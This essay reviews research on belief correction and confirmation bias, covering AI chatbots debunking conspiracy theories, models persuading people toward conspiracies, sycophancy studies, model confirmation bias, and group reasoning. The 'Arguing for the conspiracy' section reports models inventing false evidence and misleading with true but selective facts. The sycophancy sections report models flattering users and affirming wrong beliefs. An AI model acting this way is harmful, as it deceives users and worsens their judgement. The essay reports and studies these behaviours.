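All these figures come from studies in which researchers showed people the correction. In the weeks before the 2016 American election, according to Nyhan, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. If the fact-check moved those readers by 0.39 standard deviations, the average effect across everyone who read the article would be about 0.01 standard deviations.

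## Conversations with AI that correct beliefs and that confirm them

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can tailor their arguments to each person's reasons for a belief. They can also support whatever a person already thinks.

### Arguing with believers

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo argue with Americans about conspiracy theories they believed. Each participant described a theory in their own words and gave their evidence for it. The AI condensed this into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only those who rated it at least 50 continued with the experiment.

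The researchers randomly assigned these believers to discuss either the theory or an unrelated subject with the AI for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. For conversations about the theory, they gave the model the participant's reasons and rating at the start and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" the participant that they were wrong. All participants knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards, they rated the same statement again.

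In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had discussed their theory than among those who hadn't. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. In both experiments, believers who discussed their theory lost about a fifth of their initial confidence. The researchers questioned people from the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant return to the old belief. Even if the 14% who didn't reply had fully returned to it, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. Such a lasting effect is unusual, since the effects of ordinary corrections often fade.

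The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because *Science*, which published the paper, issued an expression of concern (a formal warning to readers) in 2026. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and an error in merging code had added extraneous rows to the public data. They told the journal that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and approximate size. Their corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, covers 2,044 believers and again shows a fall in belief of about 20% that was still present two months later.

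Replications by other people are more reassuring than a reanalysis by the original team. Brendan Nyhan, who helped discover the backfire effect and later played it down, says he and his students reproduced the result in two experiments (Retraction Watch, *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

The method also works on politically charged beliefs. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. The conversations reduced belief more than either an unrelated chat or a plain statement that the claim was incorrect. Belief fell most among those who held it most strongly, though they also had the most room to change. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that the method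 reduced those beliefs too.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

These conversations differ from an ordinary fact-check in many ways. The AI gives a lot of evidence, but it is also polite, patient, apparently neutral and very wordy. To find out which features matter, Costello, Pennycook and Rand ran two new experiments with 2,193 believers (*Just the Facts*, 2026). They compared the original conversation with versions that each lacked one feature. If belief falls just as far without a feature, the effect doesn't depend on it.

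| Experiment | Version | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original conversation | 10.9 |
| 1 | AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | AI told to be brief | 13.8 |
| 1 | Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | Rated statement left out the participant's evidence | 13.3 |
| 1 | Belief rated before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 |
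| 1 | AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |
| 2 | Original conversation | 14.6 |
| 2 | One message from the AI, no conversation | 11.8 |
| 2 | Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Two of the versions test whether the measured fall in belief was real. The statement that people rated often included their own evidence, so someone could have lowered their rating just because one detail turned out to be wrong. In one version, the researchers removed the evidence from the statement. In the other, they took the first rating earlier, because setting out the evidence for a belief might have changed how sure people felt before the conversation began. Belief fell by about as much with either change, so neither possibility explains the result.

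Only the version without facts was clearly weaker than the original. The AI still told participants their theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and feelings. In 91% of its opening messages, it showed sympathy for the feelings that had led to the belief and appealed to participants' concern for those who had been hurt, such as the victims of the 11 September attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

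The single message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. Most of the effect therefore doesn't require back-and-forth. But the message addressed the participant's own reasons, so we can't tell whether a good general leaflet about the same theory would have worked as well.

Costello and colleagues removed features only one at a time, so they could have missed the importance of features that substitute for each other. If either a friendly tone or an apparently neutral source is enough to make people listen, removing just one would change nothing, but removing both might ruin the effect. Experiment 1 could also reliably detect only differences of at least about six or seven points, more than half of the whole effect. If politeness accounted for a quarter of the fall in belief, the researchers would probably have missed it.

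The version without specific facts also lacked sources and logical arguments, and the AI told more stories. We therefore know that people need something this version left out, but not exactly what.

Other evidence does suggest that facts and sources help change beliefs. Costello and colleagues had another AI model rate the AI's opening messages, and belief fell further when those messages rebutted claims with more facts or cited more sources and experts. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy made no clear difference. Participants who had changed their minds mostly said that facts and logic had persuaded them. These are only correlations, and an AI may produce better facts when a theory is easier to refute.

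People also weren't simply deferring to a machine. Belief fell by 10.7 points even among people with low trust in AI, though it fell by about two points more for each step up a seven-point trust scale. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

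### How far believers moved

These experiments are strong evidence against the extreme version of a view held by many psychologists, that people adopt conspiracy theories to satisfy a need, such as a wish for certainty, control or belonging. If the need sustains the belief, facts should have little effect on it. In Experiment 2, belief fell whether people began fairly sure or completely sure. It also fell, by 7.3 points more than in the control group, among people who said that most of those close to them shared it. Having heard counterarguments before made no detectable difference.

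Motives may still play a weaker role. Among people who rated their theory as very important to their view of the world, belief fell by 9.8 points more than in the control group, compared with 14.7 points among everyone else. This difference could be due to chance, but the effect was also smaller in the 2024 experiments among people who considered their theory more important.

Most participants also remained believers. Of those who started Experiment 2 above the midpoint and had the full conversation, 23% ended below it, compared with 16.5% in Experiment 1. The average in Experiment 2 fell from 80.5 to 65.9, or from odds of about 4:1 to a little under 2:1. If we treat this average as one person's belief, that person responded as though the evidence in the whole conversation were only about twice as likely if the theory was false as if it was true. The evidence that astronauts landed on the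 Moon, for example, is much stronger than that.

Partial trust in the AI could explain why a believer's confidence falls only modestly after hearing an overwhelming case. Suppose he thinks the AI is equally likely to be honest or to be built to argue against conspiracy theories regardless of the facts. An honest AI would present such a case only if the theory were false, while a biased one would present it either way. The chance of hearing it is therefore 100% if the theory is false and 50% if it is true. The likelihood ratio is one half, and a stronger case would not change it. If his confidence in the theory drops from 80% to 67%, he may be revising correctly, given his doubts about the source.

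Trust is probably not the whole explanation, because warning people that the AI would try to change their minds should have made them more suspicious, but it had little visible effect. Openness also seems to matter. In data from 2024, people changed their beliefs by 3.7 points more for each standard deviation they scored higher on a questionnaire about actively open-minded thinking. But they filled in the questionnaire about 12 days after the conversation, so being persuaded could have led some of them to describe themselves as more open-minded.

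The participants were paid volunteers from an online research panel. They were more educated and less religious than Americans in general, and the most committed believers may never sign up for such panels. However, participants didn't know beforehand that the study was about conspiracy theories, and few dropped out when they found out. The 2026 experiments measured belief only immediately after the conversation, so the evidence that the change lasts still comes from the 2024 research.

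### Arguing for the conspiracy

If facts are what persuade people, the truth might have a natural advantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

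The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theories and fell by 12.1 when it argued against them, and the sizes of these changes did not differ significantly. The researchers expected the ordinary GPT-4o to refuse to argue for the theories, but it complied almost every time, and the effects were again about equal (11.9 points up and 12.9 down). Roughly a quarter of the checkable claims these models made in favour of the theories were false, and participants seldom had a way to notice this during the conversation. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing the arguments in favour.

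The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. When the researchers told the misled participants what had happened and had the AI rebut its own false claims, their belief in the theory ended up 5.8 points lower than at the start. This is encouraging, but people misled by an AI outside an experiment won't usually get a detailed correction a few minutes later.

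People were also more careful about what they would say in public than about what they believed privately. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theory reduced the proportion willing to share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that proportion by less than 9 points with every AI model, even when private belief had risen by 20 points or more.

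Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments also helped. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against the theories, but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing for them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't try to, and often argued against the theory instead. When it did argue for a theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect, even though hardly any of its claims were false. It did this by paltering, or misleading people with true statements. A model can mention suggestive facts and leave out the context that explains them, so a fact-checker who checks each claim separately will find little to correct.

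The last experiment used four newer models with their normal safeguards. The researchers gave them all permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, which shows that a developer can build a capable model that is hard to use this way. The companies have since replaced all four models, and the newer models may behave differently.

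It is less clear whether more persuasive AI is also less accurate. Among the three models that usually complied, the most persuasive one made the fewest false claims, but three models are far too few to establish a pattern. Before the researchers told GPT-4o to be truthful, the most accurate quarter of its conversations in favour of a theory raised belief nearly as much as the average conversation did, so lying doesn't seem to be necessary for persuasion.

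There is still a reason to expect persuasion and accuracy to conflict. Costello, Pennycook and Rand cite experiments on British political issues by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in which the most effective strategy was to have the AI offer large quantities of facts and evidence. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of true ones and start making them up.

### How users get an AI to agree with them

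An AI can strengthen a false belief without anyone instructing it to mislead. Slanted questions tend to get slanted answers from chatbots, as they do from search engines. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a review of research on human judgement and AI, argues that people approach chatbots with a preferred conclusion, phrase their questions to suit it and stop as soon as they get a fluent answer. They then feel that an independent expert has confirmed their view, although their question largely determined the reply.

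*How AI can fuel confirmation bias* adds that personalisation, a confident tone and ease of use might make this worse. A chatbot that has learned a user's politics from earlier conversations could favour answers the user likes, even when the question is neutral. Personalisation also makes the conversations with conspiracy believers possible. An AI that can rebut someone's particular reasons for believing a conspiracy theory can equally well supply stronger reasons to believe it.

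The most studied of these features is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. It arises partly because developers train their models to produce answers that people rate highly, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

Measured rates of sycophancy depend a good deal on the test. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes one study in which, when a user said they believed a wrong answer, models agreed with it 64% of the time on average. In another, models abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one in 15% of cases after the user disagreed. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports lower rates from a test in which a user kept repeating the same falsehood. Seven models affirmed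 it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, and some alternated between accepting and rejecting it. The tests are too different to show whether models have improved.

### When the examples fit the guess

Batista and Griffiths propose that sycophancy works by distorting the sample of evidence a person sees. They tested this with a version of Wason's 2-4-6 puzzle in which the player tries to work out a hidden rule, that all three numbers in a triple are even. The AI chooses the triples instead of the player, and all of them fit the rule.

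Suppose a woman guesses that the rule for a set of number triples is "even numbers going up by two", and the AI shows her 8-10-12. The true rule is any three even numbers. If the numbers go up to 20, only eight triples fit her rule, but 1,000 fit the true one (ten choices for each position). If she assumes that the AI picked at random from the triples that fit, then 8-10-12 had a 1 in 8 chance of appearing under her rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the true rule. The likelihood ratio is 125 in favour of her rule, so she should become almost certain of it. But if the AI chose 8-10-12 because it matched her guess, it would have shown her the same triple whichever rule was true, so the real likelihood ratio is 1 and she has learned nothing about which rule is true.

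She doesn't need to be biased for this to happen. Her only mistake is a false assumption about how the AI chose its example.

Batista and Griffiths also prove how beliefs change across a population of such users. Suppose everyone starts out 70% sure of one rule and 30% sure of another, and 70% of them tell the AI the first rule while 30% tell it the second. Each person then sees examples that fit the rule they named and grows steadily surer of it. Whichever rule is correct, about 70% of people end up nearly certain of the first and about 30% nearly certain of the second. The average confidence in the first rule stays at exactly 70%, because the examples contain no information about which rule is true.

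To see whether real people respond this way, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play the game with GPT-5.1. Everyone first saw the triple 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, they stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct before the AI showed them the next triple.

| How the AI chose its triples | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number triples | 29.5% | −56.8 |
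| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

GPT-5.1 had about the same effect without instructions as with instructions to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random triples were five times as likely to find the rule. Their confidence fell sharply, which was appropriate because most of them had seen their guess fail and hadn't found the right answer.

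Triples chosen to contradict people's guesses worked less well than triples chosen at random. The triple 2-8-14, for example, refutes "going up by two" but still rises in equal steps, so it may just lead people to another rule that is too narrow. Contradicting triples also beat the uninstructed AI by only a small margin (one-sided p = .043).

The task was a five-minute puzzle with nothing at stake. GPT-5.1 may have treated a player's guess as a request for an example that fit it, which is somewhat different from flattering someone about their politics. People who saw random triples were also more likely to leave without giving a final rating (16%, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the AI confirmed).

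The process could go further in a long conversation. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a model of "delusional spiraling", in which an ideal Bayesian shares a hunch, hears the AI affirm it, and returns with a bolder version that the AI affirms too. According to *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror*, formal models predict that this can happen even to users who know the chatbot may be sycophantic. These models show that a rational person could be misled this way, but they can't show how often this happens.

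### Sycophancy, extremity and overconfidence

Experiments on real opinions have found similar effects. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to Batista and Griffiths' summary, short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. They also made people rate themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic. Participants thought the sycophantic chatbot's answers were better, and they were more willing to use it again. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* quotes the researchers' conclusion that people have a "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI". A company that gives its users what they like could therefore harm their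 judgement without receiving complaints.

Sycophancy also affects how people see their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a response that either endorsed what they had done or agreed with what most people thought of it. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Those who got the sycophantic version became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

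The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that the published version of this research covers 2,405 people, and that one conversation lowered their willingness to apologise or resolve the conflict by up to 28%. Giving the AI a neutral tone didn't help, and neither did telling people the response came from an AI. The researchers also found that AI models affirm a user's actions 49% more often than humans do, a figure that Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* also reports.

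These effects depend on what researchers compare the sycophantic AI with. If the other group talks to an AI that says they behaved badly, some of the difference between the groups may come from criticism changing people's minds rather than flattery making them more sure of their views. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that affirmation and challenge may have separate effects, so its experiments compare a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presents several perspectives. Some of the experiments also include a third AI that argues back.

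### Agreement and contradiction in self-diagnosis

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment that measured the effects of agreement and contradiction separately. Eighty-one people each read eight descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each one, they chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and heard a recorded recommendation that they thought came from an AI. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance so that half agreed with the participant's choice and half didn't. Participants then chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence again.

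Agreement raised confidence by 0.96 points on average, and contradiction lowered it by only 0.09. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, reasoning that an unbiased person would lose about as much confidence from contradiction as they gained from agreement.

Even an unbiased person could become more confident after the AI contradicted her, because people could change their answer. They did so in 45.7% of the cases where the AI contradicted them, and their second rating was then about a different diagnosis. Take someone who is 50% sure of diagnosis A and 25% sure of each of two others, and who thinks the AI is right 70% of the time. If the AI says A, Bayes' rule raises her confidence in A to 82%. If it says B, she should switch to B and be 61% sure of it, which is also a rise from 50%, but a smaller one.

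The people who kept their original diagnosis provide a better test. Their confidence fell by 0.36 points after the AI contradicted them, still much less than agreement raised it. Someone who is 80% sure of A and trusts the AI to the same degree should go up to 95% if it agrees and down to 59% if it doesn't, so the fall should be larger than the rise. The smaller fall looks like confirmation bias, but the people who kept their answer were probably those who trusted the AI least, which would also make their confidence fall less.

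The more worrying result may be that participants changed nearly half of the diagnoses the AI disagreed with, although its recommendations depended only on what they had chosen and not on the symptoms. An AI like this could lead people to abandon a correct diagnosis or reassure them about a wrong one. Participants were mostly young, came largely from the researchers' own networks, and were judging invented patients. They might respond differently to their own symptoms.

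The effects were not detectably different with a human-like voice than with a mechanical one, although the researchers had expected the human-like voice to make them stronger. Style may matter more in text. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment in which the more conversational a chatbot was, the more inclined people were to trust it, even when its information was badly wrong.

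### Confirmation bias in the models

Language models can also keep a conclusion after new evidence undermines it. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine models on logic problems made of invented words, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. In a simplified example, a model is given the facts that Kitylus normally glow and that Atool is a Kitylu, and concludes that Atool glows. It then receives new facts one at a time, some that support the conclusion and others that defeat it, such as the fact that Atool is an exception. After each new fact, the model judges whether the conclusion still holds.

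Sadhu and colleagues measured confirmation bias by taking cases where a model already accepted a conclusion and comparing its accuracy after supporting facts with its accuracy after contrary ones. In 17 of 19 tests, the model was significantly more accurate after supporting facts. GPT-5.1 was the most extreme, and on one type of problem it correctly gave up its conclusion only 3.5% of the time.

The models may be ignoring new evidence altogether rather than showing confirmation bias. After a supporting fact, the right answer is the one the model has just given, so a program that always repeated its last answer would score 100% on supporting facts and 0% on contrary ones. The test can't distinguish this kind of repetition from a preference for agreeable evidence. Either way, a user who gives such a model a decisive new fact may get the old answer back.

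Letting a model reason at length before it answers can help a lot. With extended thinking, the accuracy gap for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, shrank from 67 percentage points to 1 on the harder type of problem. But GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before answering, had a gap of 67 points on the same type of problem. Newer models may do better.

The models often identified evidence against a conclusion correctly but kept the conclusion anyway. Sadhu and colleagues also asked them whether each new fact strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of the contrary facts as weakening it, but gave up the conclusion only 20% of the time. Similarly, the students in Johnson and Seifert's study remembered that the closet had been empty but still blamed the paint for the fire.

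## How groups of biased people reach accurate or false beliefs

Biased people can reach more accurate beliefs as a group than they would have alone, though even careful reasoners can talk each other into a mistake. The outcome depends in large part on who talks to whom and whose opinion counts most.

### Arguing as a division of labour

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, argue that reasoning evolved mainly for persuading other people and judging their arguments. People depend on what others tell them, but others may lie or be mistaken, so listeners have to be wary. A speaker can still convince a listener who doesn't trust them by giving reasons the listener can check. If so, people who want to persuade should look for arguments for their own side, which is confirmation bias, while listeners who want the truth should judge those arguments more evenly.

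If people really do argue for their own view and look for weaknesses in opposing ones, their bias can save a group work. Suppose a hospital committee is split over which of two scanners to buy. Each scanner's supporters make the best case for it and look for weaknesses in the case for the other, so nobody has to research both thoroughly. This works only if the members disagree, want the right answer and change their minds when they hear good arguments.

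Some evidence suggests that people are better at criticizing other people's ideas than their own. In the 2-4-6 task, fewer than one person in ten managed to test their own hypothesis by trying to refute it, even when told to. More people tried to refute the hypothesis when it supposedly came from someone else. In another experiment that Mercier and Sperber cite, nearly all mock jurors could find arguments against a verdict they hadn't chosen.

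The psychologist Jonathan Evans objects to the evolutionary account in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (2011). He accepts that reasoning may have begun as argument, but thinks people also came to use it for private reflection and important decisions. Mercier and Sperber don't rule this out. For understanding groups, the origin of reasoning matters less than whether people judge arguments fairly now.

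The death penalty experiment seems to contradict the claim that people judge arguments fairly, because students on both sides rated unwelcome studies as worse. Mercier and Sperber reply that these students already had an opinion, and so were producing counterarguments rather than judging the studies. But people who take part in debates usually have opinions too, and if every biased judgement counts as producing arguments, it is hard to see what could refute the claim. Guess and Coppock's experiments support it better, because most people in them changed their views in the direction of the evidence, even when they disliked it.

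### Four cards

The most striking evidence for group reasoning comes from another of Wason's puzzles, the selection task. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are laid out showing E, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other?

The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, but turning over the 4 is useless because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant behind it.

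Groups solve the Wason selection task more often than individuals do. About 10% of people solve it alone. In a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil, 9% of individuals solved it, and later accounts put the groups' success rate between 70% and 80%. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) lists two later comparisons with smaller gaps, one with 9% of individuals and 50% of groups succeeding, and the other with 20% and 63%.

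Some of Moshman and Geil's groups must have worked out the answer together, rather than adopting it from a member who had already solved the task. If 9% of people can solve it alone, a group of four or five has a 31% to 38% chance of including at least one of them, and these groups succeeded about twice as often as that. If 20% can solve it alone, the chance is 59% to 67%, which could explain a success rate of 63% without any joint reasoning. Even when one member has the right answer, that person has to convince the others, and transcripts show that most people gave up their first answer only after hearing why it was wrong.

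Wanting to disprove a rule also helps people test it correctly. When the rule was an unflattering stereotype about the participants' own group, more than half chose the right cards, compared with under 20% of other participants. A group that disagrees usually includes someone who wants to disprove the claim being discussed.

Groups improve much less on some other problems. Massolo and colleagues gave 239 Argentinian students eight short arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed logically. Groups got 6.07 right on average and individuals 5.70. Groups did worse than individuals on the two invalid arguments with believable conclusions, averaging 0.99 right against 1.22. One of these arguments had the premises that no writers are actresses and that some famous women are actresses, and the conclusion that some writers are not famous women. The conclusion doesn't follow, but it is true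 and everyone believes it, so nobody has much reason to look for the flaw. The evidence that groups do worse on such arguments is weak, because the analysis counted every group member separately even though each group gave a single answer.

### Partisans who compared estimates

People can also learn from each other without arguing. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, Becker, Porter and Centola had Democrats and Republicans answer factual questions on which partisan bias was likely. Participants could revise their answers after seeing estimates from members of their own party only. According to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, people in these one-party groups became more accurate and moved closer to the other party.

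Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose the true answer is 50, and three Republicans guess 52, 60 and 80. Their average is 64. If all three adopt it, their mean squared error (a standard measure that penalises large mistakes heavily) falls from 335 to 196, even though the average is still 64. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) shows that when opinions become more similar, individuals' average error nearly always falls, even if the group's average guess gets worse.

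The average improves only if accurate people move less than inaccurate ones. If the person who guessed 52 doesn't move and the others move halfway to the average, the guesses become 52, 62 and 72, and the new average is 62. This might also explain why the parties converged, because if the truth lies somewhere between their averages, moving toward it also brings them closer to each other.

The participants had a reason to be accurate, and Becker cautions that a group trying to stir up controversy might behave differently. The form of the exchange probably also matters. In *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity*, people judged whether news was true and saw their peers' judgements, either as probabilities or as verdicts of true or false. The odds that someone's judgement would improve were nearly eight times higher with probabilities, and people of every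 political leaning benefited. Part of that gap comes from how improvement was measured, since moving from 60% to 65% counts, while a verdict can improve only by flipping. But people also learn more from a probability, because someone who sees only "true" can't tell whether a peer is 51% or 99% sure.

### A model of biased learners

The philosophers Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor used simulations to find out whether confirmation bias could help a group, and they discuss the results in *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning 2* (2026). Their model works for any choice between two options, but it is easiest to picture as a group of doctors choosing between treatments A and B. B works 50% of the time and A 49.9%, and the doctors don't know which is better. Each round goes like this:

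1. Each doctor gives 1,000 patients the treatment she currently thinks is better.
2. She shows her results to the colleagues she is connected to.
3. Each colleague works out how probable those results were, given his current beliefs. If that probability is λ, he accepts the results with probability λ^t, where t is his intolerance.
4. Everyone updates by Bayes' rule on their own results and on any they accepted from colleagues.

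Suppose a doctor thinks a colleague's results had a 5% chance of occurring. If he has no bias (t = 0), he always accepts them. He accepts them 22% of the time if t = 0.5, and only 0.25% of the time if t = 2.

Early results have a large influence because beliefs are easier to change when they rest on little evidence. A doctor whose opinion of B rests on two successes and two failures expects it to work half the time, and three more failures lower her estimate to 29%. After 500 successes and 500 failures, three more failures would lower it only to 49.9%.

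An unbiased group can therefore settle too early. If early tests of B go badly by chance, everyone hears about it and switches to A. Nobody tests B any more, so the mistake goes undiscovered. In a moderately biased group, some doctors who favour B reject the bad news and keep testing it. Their results accumulate, and since every colleague has at least a small chance of accepting them, the whole group eventually agrees on one treatment. Gabriel and O'Connor found that more intolerance made groups more likely to agree on B, whichever pattern of connections they tried, but reaching agreement took longer, sometimes far longer. When the problem was easy, bias made little difference because most groups got it right anyway.

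In a version with stronger bias, doctors discard any results whose probability falls below a fixed cutoff. A doctor who is confident in A may then never accept any results from B, however many colleagues report them. The group splits into two camps that keep sharing data without influencing each other, and if the cutoff is strict enough, fewer doctors end up with the right belief.

So the benefit depends on people being open to unwelcome evidence at least occasionally. Guess and Coppock's participants seem closer to the moderate version, though people who avoid the other side's evidence altogether are closer to the strong one. Bias is also an unreliable way to improve a group. Zollman, a philosopher who has studied a similar model, reports that small changes in who is connected to whom can turn an excellent biased community into an abysmal one. The simulated doctors also report their results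 honestly and can wait as long as they like for an answer, but real groups often can't wait that long.

### Like-minded members

When everyone in a group agrees, members give arguments for the same view and nobody challenges those arguments. Mercier and Sperber expect such groups to become more extreme, and in experiments they often do. Discussion among people who disagree often makes their views less extreme.

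Groups can polarize even if nobody is biased. *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (Stein, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of 100 people who updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Each person began with one piece of evidence, which usually but not always pointed to the truth. When people met at random and could exchange a lot of evidence, everyone converged on the truth. When they mostly met others who agreed with them, exchanging a lot of evidence split the group into confident, opposing camps.

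The split occurs because people choose which evidence to pass on based on what they believe, and the recipients don't account for this selection. The woman who didn't realise that an AI had picked number triples to fit her guess made the same mistake.

Sharing more still helped on average. In Stein and colleagues' analysis, raising the amount people could exchange by one standard deviation increased the group's gain in accuracy by 0.22 standard deviations. That benefit shrank by 0.16 for each standard deviation that people's preference for like-minded partners rose above average. By these figures, sharing more became harmful only when that preference was more than about 1.4 standard deviations above average.

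Among real people, like-minded networks can help false messages travel. Linköping University's *online echo chambers structurally favor the spreading of misinformation* reports that segregation favoured misinformation in an experiment where American liberals and conservatives passed messages through either politically mixed or segregated networks. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose people pass on a false message 50% of the time if it suits their politics and 16% of the time if it doesn't. The message then has a 12.5% chance of getting through three people whose politics it suits, but only about a 4% chance of getting through three people picked at random from an evenly mixed network.

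This is compatible with the result from partisan crowds. Comparing estimates pulls people with extreme views towards the middle of their group, while forwarding messages lets each person filter what the next person sees.

One correct member may not be enough to bring a group to the right answer, especially on a political subject. In *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, Massolo and Traversi (2025) found that when only one member had solved a factual problem beforehand, the group got it right 27% of the time. With arguments about abortion, the majority's initial view explained the groups' decisions better than the idea that one correct member can persuade the rest. Groups still did better than individuals overall (77% against 67%), but 92% of the students supported abortion rights, so few groups had much disagreement.

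### Shared sources, repetition and status

Agreement is good evidence only if people reached their views separately. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that a supplement works, and two friends tell her that it does. Each friend is three times as likely to say so if it works as if it doesn't. If they formed their opinions independently, the likelihood ratios multiply to nine, and she should be 90% sure that it works. If both are repeating the same article, they have given her only one piece of evidence, and she should be 75% sure.

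People often can't tell which situation they are in or how reliable the original source was. In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) simulated people who wanted only to be accurate but had little information about their sources. A common way to judge a source is by whether its claims fit what you already believe. Judging sources this way polarised the simulated people, and so did communicating through a network. Each made the other's effect worse, especially in large networks.

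Repetition adds to the problem, because a claim seems truer each time someone hears it, even from people who all got it from the same source. *A normative theory of luck* describes a similar process in which people may copy a popular choice because they assume others know more, or because they feel uncomfortable going against the crowd. Copying makes the choice more popular, but its popularity becomes a weaker sign of what people privately think. This evidence is about choices rather than repeated factual claims, though the same process could plausibly make a rumour look well supported.

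A high-status member can have a similar effect alone. In the example with guesses of 52, 60 and 80, suppose the person who said 80 is the boss and the others move halfway towards her. The average rises from 64 to 72, further from the true answer of 50. If the person who said 52 were the boss, the average would fall to 58. *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) proves the general result that influence improves a crowd's estimate when more accurate people have more of it, and harms the estimate when they have less.

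Equal influence isn't best in every case. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of concentrating influence in a few people depended on how the group's first guesses were distributed. The same network could therefore help with one question and hurt with another.

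### Using AI to prepare people to disagree

De Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, propose using language models to make disagreement more productive. Each person would first work out a position without AI, so that group members don't all arrive with the same suggestions. A model would then help them state their case clearly, find support for it, and flatter them a little so that they feel committed to defending it. Finally, it would raise likely objections before they met the group. The researchers want people to argue with each other rather than with an AI, because they think users defer to it too readily and don't take it seriously as an opponent.

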